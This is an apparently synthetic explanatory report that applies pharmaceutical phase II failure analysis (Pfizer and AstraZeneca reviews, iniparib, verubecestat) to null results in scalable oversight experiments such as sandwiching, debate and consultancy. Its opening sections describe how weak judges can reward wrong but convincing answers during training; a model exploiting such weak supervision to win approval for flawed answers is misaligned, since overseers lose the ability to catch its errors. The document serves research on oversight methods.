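# What drug-trial failure analysis can teach about null results in scalable oversight experiments

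## Why a null oversight experiment is hard to read

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people or weaker models in charge of them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) count labels, reward signals and critiques as supervision, and they want methods that keep working after models reach roughly human-level performance. Developers train current models partly on human judgements of their answers, so if the judges cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, training rewards answers that look right even when they are wrong.

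Some experiments on scalable oversight methods end in a null result, meaning that the method shows no reliable advantage over its comparison. Researchers then face much the same question as drug developers after a failed trial. Most drug candidates that enter phase II, the stage at which developers first test whether a drug works in patients, fail there. Developers then have to ask whether the biological idea was wrong or whether a good idea failed because of the dose, the patients or the trial.

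### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

An oversight experiment can show whether a non-expert supervised a more capable system correctly only if someone knows the right answer. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to deal with this, called sandwiching. The experimenters pick a task on which a model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts or their written materials. The experts grade the outcome only at the end.

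Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician has, but also from a great deal of outdated research and amateur opinion. The experiment would test whether a group of non-clinicians can get only sound advice from the model without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. Clinicians could check the advice afterwards.

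For their own first test, they simplified the design and used answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant about specialised exam questions, or about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to read. With the assistant's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The test was small, with five people and 100 questions per task, and the analysis left out one person from each group of five because that person did better unaided than the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to people without software expertise who direct a model on a software project.

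Sandwiching specifies who takes part and who grades, but not how the non-expert gets help. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for giving that help. In debate, a protocol that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks one. The hope is that a capable opponent can discredit a false claim more easily than a true one.

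Consultancy is the usual comparison. A single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this simulates the worst case of training on human feedback, in which the human cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also study open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chose, and a baseline in which the judge answers without help.

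An invented question shows the difference. A disease affects one person in 500. A test catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 4 per cent of healthy people. If a patient tests positive, is she more likely to be ill or healthy? She is more likely to be healthy, because among 500 people the test flags the one who is ill and about 20 who are not. A judge with no training in statistics may well say she is ill.

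In a debate, one debater defends "ill" by stressing that the test never misses a case and wrongly flags only one in 25 healthy people. The other replies that there are 20 false alarms for every true case. The judge can check that count without knowing statistics, and doing so should change her mind. In a consultancy where the adviser has been assigned the wrong answer, the same judge hears only the first argument. She can ask how often the test errs, but the reply will be true and misleading. Unless she thinks to ask how rare the disease is, she will probably stay with "ill". In open consultancy, the adviser would argue for whichever answer it believed, so trusting it would lead her to the right answer only when the adviser was right.

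Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Early reading-comprehension debates between humans failed to help judges. Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks with AI models in every role and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them. The results were weaker when they compared debate with direct answering. Debate helped most of the judges when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, as in the question about the disease, the gain was small or absent for the judges that best represented weak supervision of a strong model.

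Later work has not settled the matter. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate with a critic on five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They found clear gains in three pairings and none in the other two. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while most of their weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain and some got worse. With only the AI judges, the study would have produced a largely null result.

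### The phases of a drug trial

*Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* (Mann, Felker and colleagues, 2025) describes the three phases in which developers test a new drug in people. Phase I, which usually begins with healthy volunteers, produces the first data on safety and on how the body takes up and clears the drug. Phase II tests effectiveness and dosing in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred. Phase III provides the evidence regulators need to approve the drug for a particular use.

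Before phase II, the evidence for an idea such as "blocking this molecule relieves this disease" comes mainly from cells and animals, which Mann and colleagues warn rarely reproduce the complexity of human illness. In heart failure research, for example, the laboratory models typically have a sudden heart injury, while patients have a chronic condition. Healthy volunteers can't test the idea either, because they don't have the disease. Phase II is therefore the first test of whether the idea works in patients, and developers call success at this stage proof of concept. According to an industry analysis that Mann and colleagues cite, only 29 per cent of drug programmes achieve it, a notably lower success rate than in phase I or phase III. For new cardiovascular drugs, the figure is about 21 per cent.

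Bad ideas cause some of those failures, but perhaps not all of them. Phase II trials are small, their patients differ from one another, and follow-up is short. The trials also often measure a stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as the level of a protein in the blood. Two large trials of the diabetes drug empagliflozin in heart failure found a significant benefit on deaths and hospital admissions, although earlier trials had found no change in the blood marker that cardiologists often use as a stand-in. A company that had ended development because the marker didn't change would have abandoned a drug that works.

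### One result, several possible causes

An oversight experiment likewise tests several things at once, so different problems can produce the same null result. Suppose that 100 judges read debates on questions like the one about the disease and do no better than judges who answered alone. Perhaps the idea behind debate is wrong, and a fluent false argument persuades people as well as a true one does. But the honest debater may never have produced the count of false alarms, or the judges may have had only one minute to read three pages that included it. The judges may also have been statistics students who already knew the answer, or the experiment may have had too few questions to detect a modest gain.

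A null result is an idea failure if the assumed mechanism does not work, and an implementation failure if the mechanism is sound but was badly delivered, dosed, targeted or measured. A null result that would have been likely in either case is uninformative. Suppose, for illustration, that the idea is sound, and that delivery, strength, choice of people and questions, and measurement each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being good enough. All four will be good enough only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9^4), so a sound idea would give a null result in at least one experiment in three.

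Evaluators of public-health programmes have used this distinction for years. *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial*, which accompanied a trial of sanitation and infant nutrition, uses the terms theory failure and implementation failure. It cautions that researchers can rarely tell the two apart after a negative result unless they also track what happened between the intervention and the outcome. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result* found both kinds of failure in the 3D trial, which reorganised care for patients with several chronic illnesses and did not improve their quality of life. The evaluators concluded that the line between the two is less clear than the terms imply, but kept the distinction because it showed them which parts of the programme could be repaired.

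Kenton and colleagues met the same difficulty with debate. They suggest that fine-tuning had prepared their judge models better for answering plain questions than for judging debates, and they note that they had not trained their debaters to debate. Either would make the weak results an implementation failure. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment could not confirm them.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that show how hard it is to make progress by running another experiment. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, with help from a language model they knew was usually right. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. This did not help overall, although an exploratory analysis found that it helped on the questions the model got wrong.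 The researchers said they might have missed an effect because participants may not have been very committed, spent a median of seven minutes on each question, and could not consult outside sources.

The second study addressed all three points. It recruited 106 freelancers whom the team had already tested on a smaller version of the task, paid them far more, and asked for about 20 minutes of online research on each of 48 questions. The result was null again. Participants were correct 73 per cent of the time with the extra help and 74 per cent without it.

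The second null result bears on a different idea from the first, because the researchers changed the help as well as the conditions. Instead of arguments for both answers, participants received a list of questions to research, which the model itself had written. The researchers never retested the two-sided arguments under the better conditions, so this result can't show that those arguments fail. The list also had its own delivery problem. When the model's answer was wrong, domain experts judged that at least one question could steer a non-expert towards the truth, but often fewer than half would. Still, there is some evidence of a deeper failure. Participants in both groups grew more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong, as one would expect if people look for confirmation of an answer they already trust.

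### Matching the categories

Drug developers address this problem by checking the parts of the bundle separately instead of treating "the trial failed" as one event. The table pairs five categories of drug failure with possible counterparts in oversight research. The drug categories draw on the kind of questions that Pfizer and AstraZeneca asked when they reviewed their own failed projects. The counterparts are this report's proposal. No published work appears to have applied phase II failure categories to oversight experiments, so the only support for each pairing is the argument given for that row.

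| Category | In a drug trial | Proposed counterpart in an oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Does the molecule or process that the drug acts on drive the disease? | Does the assumed mechanism help judges at all? For debate: does an opponent expose false claims more easily than true ones? |
| Exposure | Did enough of the drug reach the place where it acts? | Did useful criticism reach the judge, and did the judge check it? |
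| Dose | Was the amount high enough, for long enough? | Were the debaters skilled enough, and did the judge have enough rounds and time? |
| Population | Did these patients have the form of the disease that the drug treats? | Did these judges need help on these questions, and were the debaters able to give it? |
| Design | Could the trial have detected a real benefit? | Were there enough questions, a fair comparison and room for accuracy to rise? |

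Other researchers have borrowed different methods from medicine. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) models an experiment on a dose-response study, with the share of AI agents that receive a safety prompt as the dose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials of how AI systems affect human performance. Good standards make an uninformative null less likely, but a researcher who already has a null result still needs a way to find its cause.

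The first pairing is probably the weakest. A drug's target is usually a physical thing that a laboratory can isolate and measure, whereas the "target" of debate is a claim about how arguments affect a judge. That claim may hold for one kind of question and fail for another.

What a research group should do next depends on the diagnosis. If the idea has failed, better debaters and longer time limits would waste money. If the delivery failed, dropping the protocol would discard a method that might have worked, which the 3D evaluators also feared for their own programme. Mann and colleagues report that sponsors are nonetheless inclined to continue, both because they have already spent so much and because they think a halted drug might have succeeded. In AI, persisting with an unsound protocol could do harm well beyond wasting the research budget. As Elasky and colleagues point out, a judge who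 endorses wrong answers during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

Oversight researchers have one large advantage over drug companies. *Model Medicine* (2026), which proposes a clinical framework for AI models, observes that an experimenter can copy the "patient" and treat only one of the two copies. When the judge is an AI model, a team that suspects the dose was too low can rerun the same judge on the same questions at a higher dose. Human judges remember the questions, so a team that uses them has to recruit new judges.

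## How drug companies classify their failures

A drug company can't rerun a failed trial on copies of the same patients, so it has to look for the cause in its records. In a failure review, a team gathers many past projects, works out what each one measured, and assigns a cause to every project that stopped. The results depend on which projects the team includes, who assigns the causes, and how much evidence they require.

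### Pfizer's three conditions

Pfizer reviewed 44 drug programmes that had reached a decision in phase II between 2005 and 2009. Ten of them went on to phase III, and most of the failures were due to lack of efficacy. But Zhu (2021), in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, reports that in 43 per cent of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the drug's mechanism, so Pfizer still did not know whether the biological idea was wrong.

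The reviewers identified three conditions that made success more likely, which they called the three pillars of survival. Enough of the drug has to reach the place where it is meant to act and stay there long enough, it has to bind to its target there, and the binding has to produce the expected change in the body. A drug can meet all three conditions and still do nothing for patients, because the target may not matter to the disease. In that case the failure is evidence against the idea behind the drug, but not if the drug never reached its target.

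Paul Morgan of AstraZeneca presented a breakdown of Pfizer's results at a Brookings Institution conference, and his slides appear in Rogge (2015), *Improving Productivity in Pharmaceutical Research and Development*.

| Evidence the programme had | Programmes | Tested the mechanism | Started phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, binding and activity | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Exposure and binding | 12 | 5 | 2 |
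| Binding and activity | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| None, or only partial | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The slides list 45 programmes, one more than the published review. In the published review, 8 of the 14 programmes with all three kinds of evidence advanced (57 per cent), compared with 2 of the other 30 (7 per cent). If the evidence were unrelated to success, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such reviews.

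The result in the column on testing the mechanism is partly true by definition, because nobody can claim that a trial tested a target without knowing whether the drug reached it. The phase III column is the real finding, although it records company decisions as well as trial results. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020) reports that 14 programmes (32 per cent) had a positive result at proof of concept, so at least four of the programmes that did not advance had positive results.

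The type of disease may also partly explain the link between evidence and success. As Zhu points out, developers cannot directly measure drug levels in the human brain, so programmes for brain diseases are more likely to lack evidence of exposure. Psychiatric drugs also have the lowest phase II success rate of any major disease area, at 24 per cent compared with 31 per cent overall. If many of the 12 programmes in the bottom row targeted brain diseases, they may have failed partly because those diseases are hard to treat. The reviewers also presumably knew which programmes had succeeded when they judged the evidence, and knowing that a drug failed makes a weak binding study look weaker.

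### AstraZeneca's 200 questions

AstraZeneca reviewed its small-molecule drugs, which are chemically made compounds rather than biological products such as antibodies, from 2005 to 2010. According to the slides in Rogge, the review covered more than 80 per cent of the portfolio. The team left out some old projects and some whose data were hard to obtain. Leaving these out may have made the company's performance look better than it was, since badly run projects often have poor records.

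Reviewers answered a survey of 200 questions about each project. They asked, for example, whether there was laboratory evidence for the target in the intended disease, and whether the drug bound to the target adequately. They held interviews to get additional information, drafted a short evaluation of the project, and finalised it in working sessions. From these evaluations the company drew five things that a project has to get right:

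- the right target, with a strong link to the disease;
- the right tissue, meaning that enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it acts;
- the right safety, with a clear margin between a useful dose and a harmful one;
- the right patients, who are the people most likely to respond;
- the right commercial potential, meaning an advantage over the treatments that will be available by then.

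AstraZeneca added the right culture as a sixth factor, because teams also have to be willing to act on the answers.

Some failures fit this scheme easily. Laboratory data suggested that AstraZeneca's compound AZD3839 could disturb the heart's rhythm, so the company designed an early human study to watch for this. The study also tracked a blood marker of the drug's intended effect. The doses that moved the marker were too close to the doses that affected the heart, and the company stopped developing the drug. The cause of the failure was clear because the study had measured both the intended effect and the harm.

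Other failures are harder to classify. The slides include an example evaluation of a drug meant to stop tumours from invading other tissue. Its target had good support from laboratory evidence but none from patients, and the drug failed for lack of efficacy in the later part of phase II (phase IIb). The reviewers noted that the choice of chemotherapy might have contributed. Either the target was wrong or the trial combined a useful drug with the wrong chemotherapy, and the evaluation doesn't show which.

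Of the projects that AstraZeneca closed for lack of efficacy, 40 per cent had no data linking the target to the disease. Among projects that had an efficacy biomarker (a measurement that gives an early sign of whether a drug is working) when phase IIa began, 82 per cent had succeeded or were still running, compared with 29 per cent of those without one. Hindsight is less of a worry for this comparison, because a project's records should show whether it had a biomarker then. But counting running projects as successes favours those too young to have failed.

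The mix of causes also depends on the phase, so a single list covering all phases would hide the differences. Lack of efficacy mostly appears from phase II onwards, while toxicity can stop a drug sooner. Toxicity stopped 48 of AstraZeneca's candidates before human trials and another 33 in phases I and II. Harm to the nervous system accounted for 7 per cent of the toxic effects found before human trials and 38 per cent of those found in people, perhaps because rats can't report symptoms such as dizziness.

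### What outsiders can code

Employees who held shares in AstraZeneca wrote its review. Insiders know things that are never published, but they may also prefer some explanations to others. For example, a project team may find it easier to accept that the dose was wrong than that it spent years on the wrong target.

Outside researchers have no project to protect, but they can classify only the reasons that companies disclose. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined 36 datasets from 17 papers on why drugs failed in human trials between 1963 and 2016. They attributed 77 per cent of failures, on average, to biological reasons and the rest to commercial, strategic and other reasons. Several of them work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and they acknowledge this. They registered their protocol in advance, and two reviewers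 extracted the data independently.

The study's categories suit its question of how often drugs fail on properties that companies have already tested in animals. They are much less useful for separating idea failures from implementation failures. "Biological" includes both lack of efficacy and problems with how the body absorbs and clears the drug, so it covers drugs that had the wrong target as well as drugs that never reached the right one. Failures with undisclosed reasons count as non-biological. If companies don't disclose why some ineffective drugs were dropped, or attribute those failures to strategy, the true biological share is higher than 77 per cent.

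### Did the reviews raise success rates?

AstraZeneca then used the five "rights" to guide its project decisions. It later reported that its success rate, from choosing a candidate drug to completing phase III, had risen from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016.

Pfizer's phase II success rate rose even more. According to Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate*, it averaged 15 per cent over the five years to 2015 and was 52 per cent in the company's 2020 analysis, when the industry average was 29 per cent. In *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed*, Pfizer reports that the rate had reached 60 per cent by the end of 2021. It also reports that by the end of 2022, 18 per cent of its new drugs were getting from the first human trial to approval, nearly ten times the 2010 rate.

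These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could explain them. Part of the improvement may be recovery from a bad run. AstraZeneca's productivity in 2005–2010 was below the industry average, and a company that starts unusually low tends to improve whatever it does. But such a recovery would be expected to bring AstraZeneca back only to the average, and it did better. Filipova and colleagues found that 78 per cent of its 102 candidates in 2012–2016 failed in human trials, compared with 87 to 95 per cent in the other estimates for the 2000s and 2010s.

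Pfizer also changed what it worked on. According to Scrip's *A Slimmed-Down Pfizer Sets A New R&D Goal*, the company had 104 new drugs in human trials across ten disease areas at the end of 2010, and 54 across five areas in 2020. It had left neuroscience, where drugs often fail, but that can't explain most of the rise in its phase II success rate from 15 to 52 per cent. Suppose a quarter of Pfizer's phase II programmes had been in neuroscience and all of them had failed. For the overall rate to be 15 per cent, the other programmes must have succeeded 20 per cent of the time, so dropping neuroscience would have raised the rate only to 20 per cent. The move towards other types of drug, and perhaps towards targets that scientists already understood well, could have mattered more.

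A stricter entry test for phase II would also raise the phase II success rate, because weak drugs would fail earlier. Pfizer's phase I success rate stayed at 48 per cent, so the failures did not simply move to phase I, but the company may have dropped more drugs before any human trial.

The timing also makes the review's effect harder to judge. Pfizer reviewed decisions made up to 2009, in which 23 per cent of programmes advanced, yet its average over the five years to 2015 was only 15 per cent. The review may plausibly have taken time to affect results, because many of the drugs in phase II during those years would have been chosen under the old rules. But a long delay also leaves more time for unrelated changes to affect them.

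Success rates also depend on how analysts count. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* puts phase II success across the industry at 58 per cent, whereas two earlier analyses found 32 and 31 per cent. It attributes the difference to filling in missing trials when tracing each drug's path. AstraZeneca's 19 per cent is probably the product of success rates that different drugs achieved at different stages, because developing a drug takes more than 13 years on average and few of the candidates chosen in 2012 could have completed phase III by 2016. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, regard this phase-by-phase method as biased and instead compare the number of drugs entering phase I with the number approved.

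The improvements are probably real, and better failure analysis probably contributed to them. Nobody can say how much, because neither company kept a comparable group of projects under the old rules.

### Sorting results before looking for causes

Pfizer and AstraZeneca began with projects that had stopped or advanced. *Beyond the P Value* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) begins earlier, with the kind of result a trial produced. Its framework for late-stage cancer trials first sorts unsuccessful and ambiguous results into five classes. The next steps are to look for flaws in the design, conduct or statistics, and to recommend a better trial, further validation, a narrower group of patients, or giving up. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each class and a proposed counterpart in oversight research.

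| Class | Cancer trial | Proposed oversight counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| True negative | Adding ipilimumab to pembrolizumab for lung cancer did not lengthen survival (21.4 months against 21.9) | A large, well-run experiment with capable debaters finds no gain |
| False negative | Adding pembrolizumab to lenvatinib for liver cancer narrowly missed the statistical threshold (survival of 21.2 months against 19) | A real gain narrowly misses the threshold |
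| Inconclusive | Nivolumab before lung cancer surgery missed the threshold in an early analysis of survival but met it in the final one | Help appears only on some questions, in an analysis that nobody had planned |
| Positive but irrelevant | A drug combination for liver cancer delayed progression but did not lengthen survival (15.4 months against 15.5) | Debate beats consultancy but not a judge working alone |
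| Not superior but valuable | Monitoring patients with oesophageal cancer after chemotherapy and radiotherapy was no worse for survival than standard surgery | A protocol matches expert review at a lower cost |

The "positive but irrelevant" class is especially useful for oversight research because a review limited to null results would miss it. If Kenton and colleagues had compared debate only with consultancy, debate would have looked like a success even on the tasks where it barely improved on direct answering.

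The distinction between true and false negatives is much less secure. Li and colleagues define a false negative as a trial in which an effective treatment misses the threshold because of some flaw, but the trial was supposed to find out whether the treatment is effective. Of two lung cancer trials, they class PACIFIC-2 as a true negative and KEYNOTE-789 as a false negative. Patients on the drug got worse or died at 0.85 times the rate of the comparison group in PACIFIC-2, and died at 0.84 times the rate in KEYNOTE-789. PACIFIC-2 showed no sign of longer survival, which is some reason to treat the trials differently. But the plausible range in KEYNOTE-789 ran from a 31 per cent lower death rate to a 2 per cent higher one, so "inconclusive" seems a better label for that trial.

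The order of the steps is also a problem. Reviewers must know that a trial was well designed and large enough before they can call its result a true negative, but they don't look for flaws until after they classify it. An oversight review could avoid this by first sorting results only by effect size and uncertainty, then checking the experiment before deciding whether a negative result was true or false.

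### What a review of oversight experiments would need

A review of oversight experiments would have to include successes. If eight out of ten null debate experiments used debaters with no training in debate, and eight out of ten successful ones did too, those figures would give no reason to blame the lack of training for the failures. Pfizer could link missing evidence to failure only because it also looked at the programmes that advanced.

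A similar review of oversight experiments would also need a list of all the experiments started, not only those published. A drug company has records of its own projects, but an outside reviewer of oversight research has mainly papers, and researchers may never write up a null result. A large AI developer could avoid this problem by reviewing all its internal experiments, as AstraZeneca did with most of its drugs. Otherwise, research groups would have to register experiments before running them.

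At least two people who did not work on the experiment should code the cause of a null result. To limit hindsight bias, they could judge the setup before seeing the results, then interview the research team. They would need a written rule for the evidence each cause requires, and should be allowed to answer "cannot tell". Debates leave transcripts, so a coder can check whether the honest debater made the decisive point, which is far easier than finding out how much of a drug reached someone's brain.

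Coders should also be free to record more than one cause. The second study by Recchia and colleagues, for example, showed signs of both a delivery problem and a problem with the idea, and a coder who had to pick one would leave out the other.

Even a careful review could not produce an attrition rate for debate like those for drugs. An attrition rate is the number of candidates that fail divided by the number that enter. A drug is a fixed molecule, and a programme that enters phase II eventually either advances or stops. But debate is a family of procedures that researchers keep testing with new models, judges and questions, and there is no agreed point at which they decide whether to stop developing it. It is also unclear what counts as one result. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models, so their paper could count as one mixed result, or as three successes and two nulls. Those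 five results share a method and a research team, so they carry less information than five independent experiments.

There would in any case be too few null experiments to estimate reliably what share are idea failures. Suppose that reviewers found 30 and judged 12 of them to be idea failures. Even if the 30 were a random sample and every judgement was correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 58 per cent. Dividing the experiments by protocol and type of judge would leave only a handful in each group. Drug researchers have far more data, and their estimates of failure rates still differ. Filipova and colleagues cite one estimate that 89 per cent of drugs failed in human trials between 1991 and 2000, and another, from a different database, of 81 per cent for 1989 to 2002.

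A few dozen experiments would be enough to count how many null results came with the measurements needed to explain them. Pfizer's 43 per cent came from this kind of count. If most null debate experiments had no record of whether the judge had read the decisive argument, researchers would know to record that in the next one.

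## Checking that the intervention reached its target

Target engagement is measured evidence that an intervention acted on its target in the setting where researchers tested it. In a scalable oversight experiment, a researcher can check for it by recording whether the judge read the decisive argument. Without that evidence, a null result cannot count against the idea being tested. Pfizer's reviewers lacked it for 43 per cent of their programmes.

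### From dose to outcome

A drug has to complete several steps in sequence before a patient benefits. The AstraZeneca slides in Rogge list these steps and give a type of measurement for each.

| Link | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|
| Drug concentration | The amount of free drug in the blood or at the place where it acts |
| Target binding | The share of target molecules that the drug occupies, for example on a PET scan with a radioactive tracer |
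| Biochemical effect | The level of a substance that the target produces |
| Physiological response | A change in the tissue that is directly linked to the disease |
| Disease process | A marker of the disease itself |
| Patient outcome | A result that regulators accept, such as pain relief |

The slides also distinguish properties of the compound from properties of the biological system. The compound largely determines how much drug reaches the target and how well it binds, while later effects depend mostly on the patient's biology. A better compound might therefore repair a break early in the chain, but a better compound for the same target probably won't repair a late one.

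Cancer researchers turned a similar chain into a list of questions in 2002 and called it the pharmacological audit trail. According to *Tissue-Based Approaches to Study Pharmacodynamic Endpoints in Early Phase Oncology Clinical Trials* (Ang, Kaye and Banerji, 2012), researchers ask whether the tumour has the target, whether enough drug reaches the tumour, whether the drug acts on the target, whether the surrounding biochemical pathway changes, whether the desired biological effect follows, and whether the patient responds. A "no" to any question makes the later answers hard to interpret.

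*Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* (Blagg and Workman, 2017) uses "target engagement" more narrowly, to mean only binding, and calls the immediate effects of binding "target modulation". The broader sense is more useful for oversight experiments, which have nothing like molecular binding to measure.

AstraZeneca had evidence for most of the chain with its lung cancer drug AZD9291. In mice, the company linked the drug's concentration to its binding to a growth receptor, then to the receptor's activity, and then to tumour growth. The drug later produced a response in 59 per cent of 157 patients whose tumours had the mutation it was designed for. If it had failed in those patients, the company would have had a good idea of where to look for the cause.

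Where researchers take the measurement also matters. A tumour biopsy is the best evidence that a cancer drug reached its target, but it is invasive and hard to repeat, so early trials often use blood cells, skin or plucked hairs instead. Ang and colleagues warn that these tissues may contain a different concentration of the drug and lack the mutations that drive the cancer. Researchers can use both kinds of sample. In an early trial of the drug 17-AAG, the team took biopsies only after blood tests had shown enough drug in the plasma and the expected change in blood cells.

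### Iniparib

Iniparib was supposed to block PARP, an enzyme that helps cells repair their DNA. Tumours with a faulty BRCA gene already lack one way of repairing DNA, so blocking PARP can kill them while sparing most healthy cells. Researchers hoped this approach would also work in triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors that other breast cancer drugs act on.

*Targeted Treatment of Metastatic Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (Madsen, Eefsen and colleagues, 2024) summarises a phase II trial in which 123 patients had chemotherapy with or without iniparib. Median survival was 12.3 months with the drug and 7.7 months without it. The phase III trial used the same design, doses and schedule in 519 patients, but median survival was 11.8 months with iniparib and 11.1 months without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cancer took a month longer to progress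 with iniparib, but according to *Phase III study of iniparib plus gemcitabine and carboplatin* (2014), the trial did not meet the criteria set in advance for either progression or survival.

Ang and colleagues explain that iniparib's developers measured PARP inhibition in patients' blood cells in early trials and used the results to choose the dose. By 2012, nobody had published evidence that iniparib inhibited PARP in patients' tumours, where the drug was meant to act.

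Laboratory work then cast doubt on whether iniparib was a PARP inhibitor. A product of the drug had reportedly blocked the enzyme in cell-free experiments. *Failure of iniparib to inhibit poly(ADP-Ribose) polymerase in vitro* (2012) compared iniparib with two established PARP inhibitors, olaparib and veliparib, in intact cells. Olaparib and veliparib reduced the substance that PARP makes and selectively killed cells with DNA-repair defects. Iniparib had little or no such effect. It killed cells only at high concentrations, and it killed both normal and cancerous cells. A second paper, *Iniparib Nonselectively Modifies Cysteine-Containing Proteins in Tumor Cells* (2012), also concluded that iniparib was not a genuine PARP inhibitor.

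The first of these papers is convincing because it also tested olaparib and veliparib. The test detected PARP inhibition by both drugs, so iniparib's null result probably means that it did not inhibit PARP. Without those comparisons, the result could also have meant that the test was too insensitive to detect inhibition.

The phase II results may have contained an earlier clue. MDedge reported that a doctor commenting on them was surprised that iniparib had not made chemotherapy more toxic, since most PARP inhibitors can do so, particularly in the blood. The AstraZeneca slides have a category for effects that a drug produces through its target in tissues unrelated to the disease. The absence of such a side effect is weak evidence, because a drug might just be unusually safe, but it would have justified examining the tumour again.

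The phase III result therefore provides almost no evidence about PARP inhibition, but it still influenced opinion. Olaparib also did poorly in an ovarian cancer trial that year. *Failed Drugs Expose Preclinical Blunders*, in The Scientist, reports that after the two setbacks the researcher Scott Kaufmann found that clinicians did not want to open more trials of PARP inhibitors. Olaparib and another PARP inhibitor, talazoparib, are now recommended first-line treatments for metastatic breast cancer in patients who inherited a BRCA mutation.

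Despite that success, a real PARP inhibitor might have failed iniparib's trial, because the programme may have had the wrong patients as well as the wrong drug. Only about 5 per cent of breast cancer patients carry an inherited BRCA mutation, and the iniparib phase II trial did not report which patients had one. Madsen and colleagues also describe a trial of veliparib, a real PARP inhibitor, in 45 patients with triple-negative breast cancer. Their cancer progressed after 2.1 months with the drug and 1.9 months without it.

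The iniparib case is also a reason to check target engagement after a positive result. If anyone had shown after phase II that the drug did not inhibit PARP in tumours, the survival gain would have looked more like chance or an unexplained effect, and the developers would have had reason to investigate before recruiting 519 patients.

### Verubecestat

Verubecestat failed despite much better evidence that it engaged its target. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of the protein fragment amyloid-beta in the brain sets off the damage of Alzheimer's disease. Verubecestat blocks BACE-1, an enzyme that makes one of the two cuts needed to produce the fragment.

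Egan (2018) reports a trial in 1,958 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, who took one of two doses or a placebo for 78 weeks. The links of the chain held up as follows:

- Drug levels were similar to those in phase I studies.
- A fragment that BACE-1 releases when it cuts fell by 77 to 86 per cent in the spinal fluid, so the drug was clearly blocking the enzyme.
- The two main forms of amyloid-beta fell by 63 to 81 per cent, while levels in the placebo group changed by less than 10 per cent.
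- Brain scans showed slightly less amyloid in the treated groups.
- Scores on a 70-point scale of cognitive problems worsened by 7.9 points on the low dose, 8.0 on the high dose and 7.7 on placebo.

The biological measurements came from small subgroups. Fewer than 50 patients in each group contributed spinal fluid results on another protein, tau, and 10 to 20 had the brain scans. Small subgroups were enough to detect such a large fall in amyloid-beta, and using them spared most patients a lumbar puncture.

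One explanation was that treatment had started too late. Egan, Kost and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized Trial of Verubecestat for Prodromal Alzheimer’s Disease*, therefore tested 1,454 people who had memory problems and amyloid in the brain but not yet dementia, and who they estimated were three to four years earlier in the disease. The drug again lowered amyloid-beta, and the researchers concluded that it was acting on its intended target. But patients on the high dose declined more than those on placebo, and 25.5 per 100 progressed to dementia each year, compared with 19.3 on placebo.

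Unlike the iniparib trial, these trials count against the treatment idea, because nobody can plausibly claim that too little verubecestat reached the enzyme. They still don't refute the whole amyloid hypothesis, because there is weaker evidence that reducing production of the fragment changed the disease process. In the second trial, the amyloid signal on brain scans fell by 0.04 from 0.87 on the high dose, and it would have had to reach 0.69 for a scan to count as negative. The drug greatly reduced the production of new amyloid-beta but removed little of the amyloid already there.

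Verubecestat could also have helped and harmed patients at the same time. BACE-1 may help synapses, the connections between nerve cells, work normally, and verubecestat also blocks a related enzyme, BACE-2. If blocking either enzyme impaired thinking, that harm could have hidden a benefit from lower amyloid-beta. Zakaib's *Results from Verubecestat APECS Trial Published* quotes one view that lowering amyloid-beta seems ineffective and that the field should turn to other targets, but reports that other scientists still saw promise in a lower or intermittent dose.

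### Engagement in psychological treatment

Funders have applied the same check to talking therapies, which have no molecule to trace. In 2014 the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) began requiring target engagement in the clinical trials it funded, including trials of psychological treatments. Applicants had to name a process the treatment was meant to change, such as a habit of attention or activity in a brain circuit, and say how they would measure it. Under NIMH's two-stage grants, a team received money for the second stage only if it first showed that the treatment changed the target.

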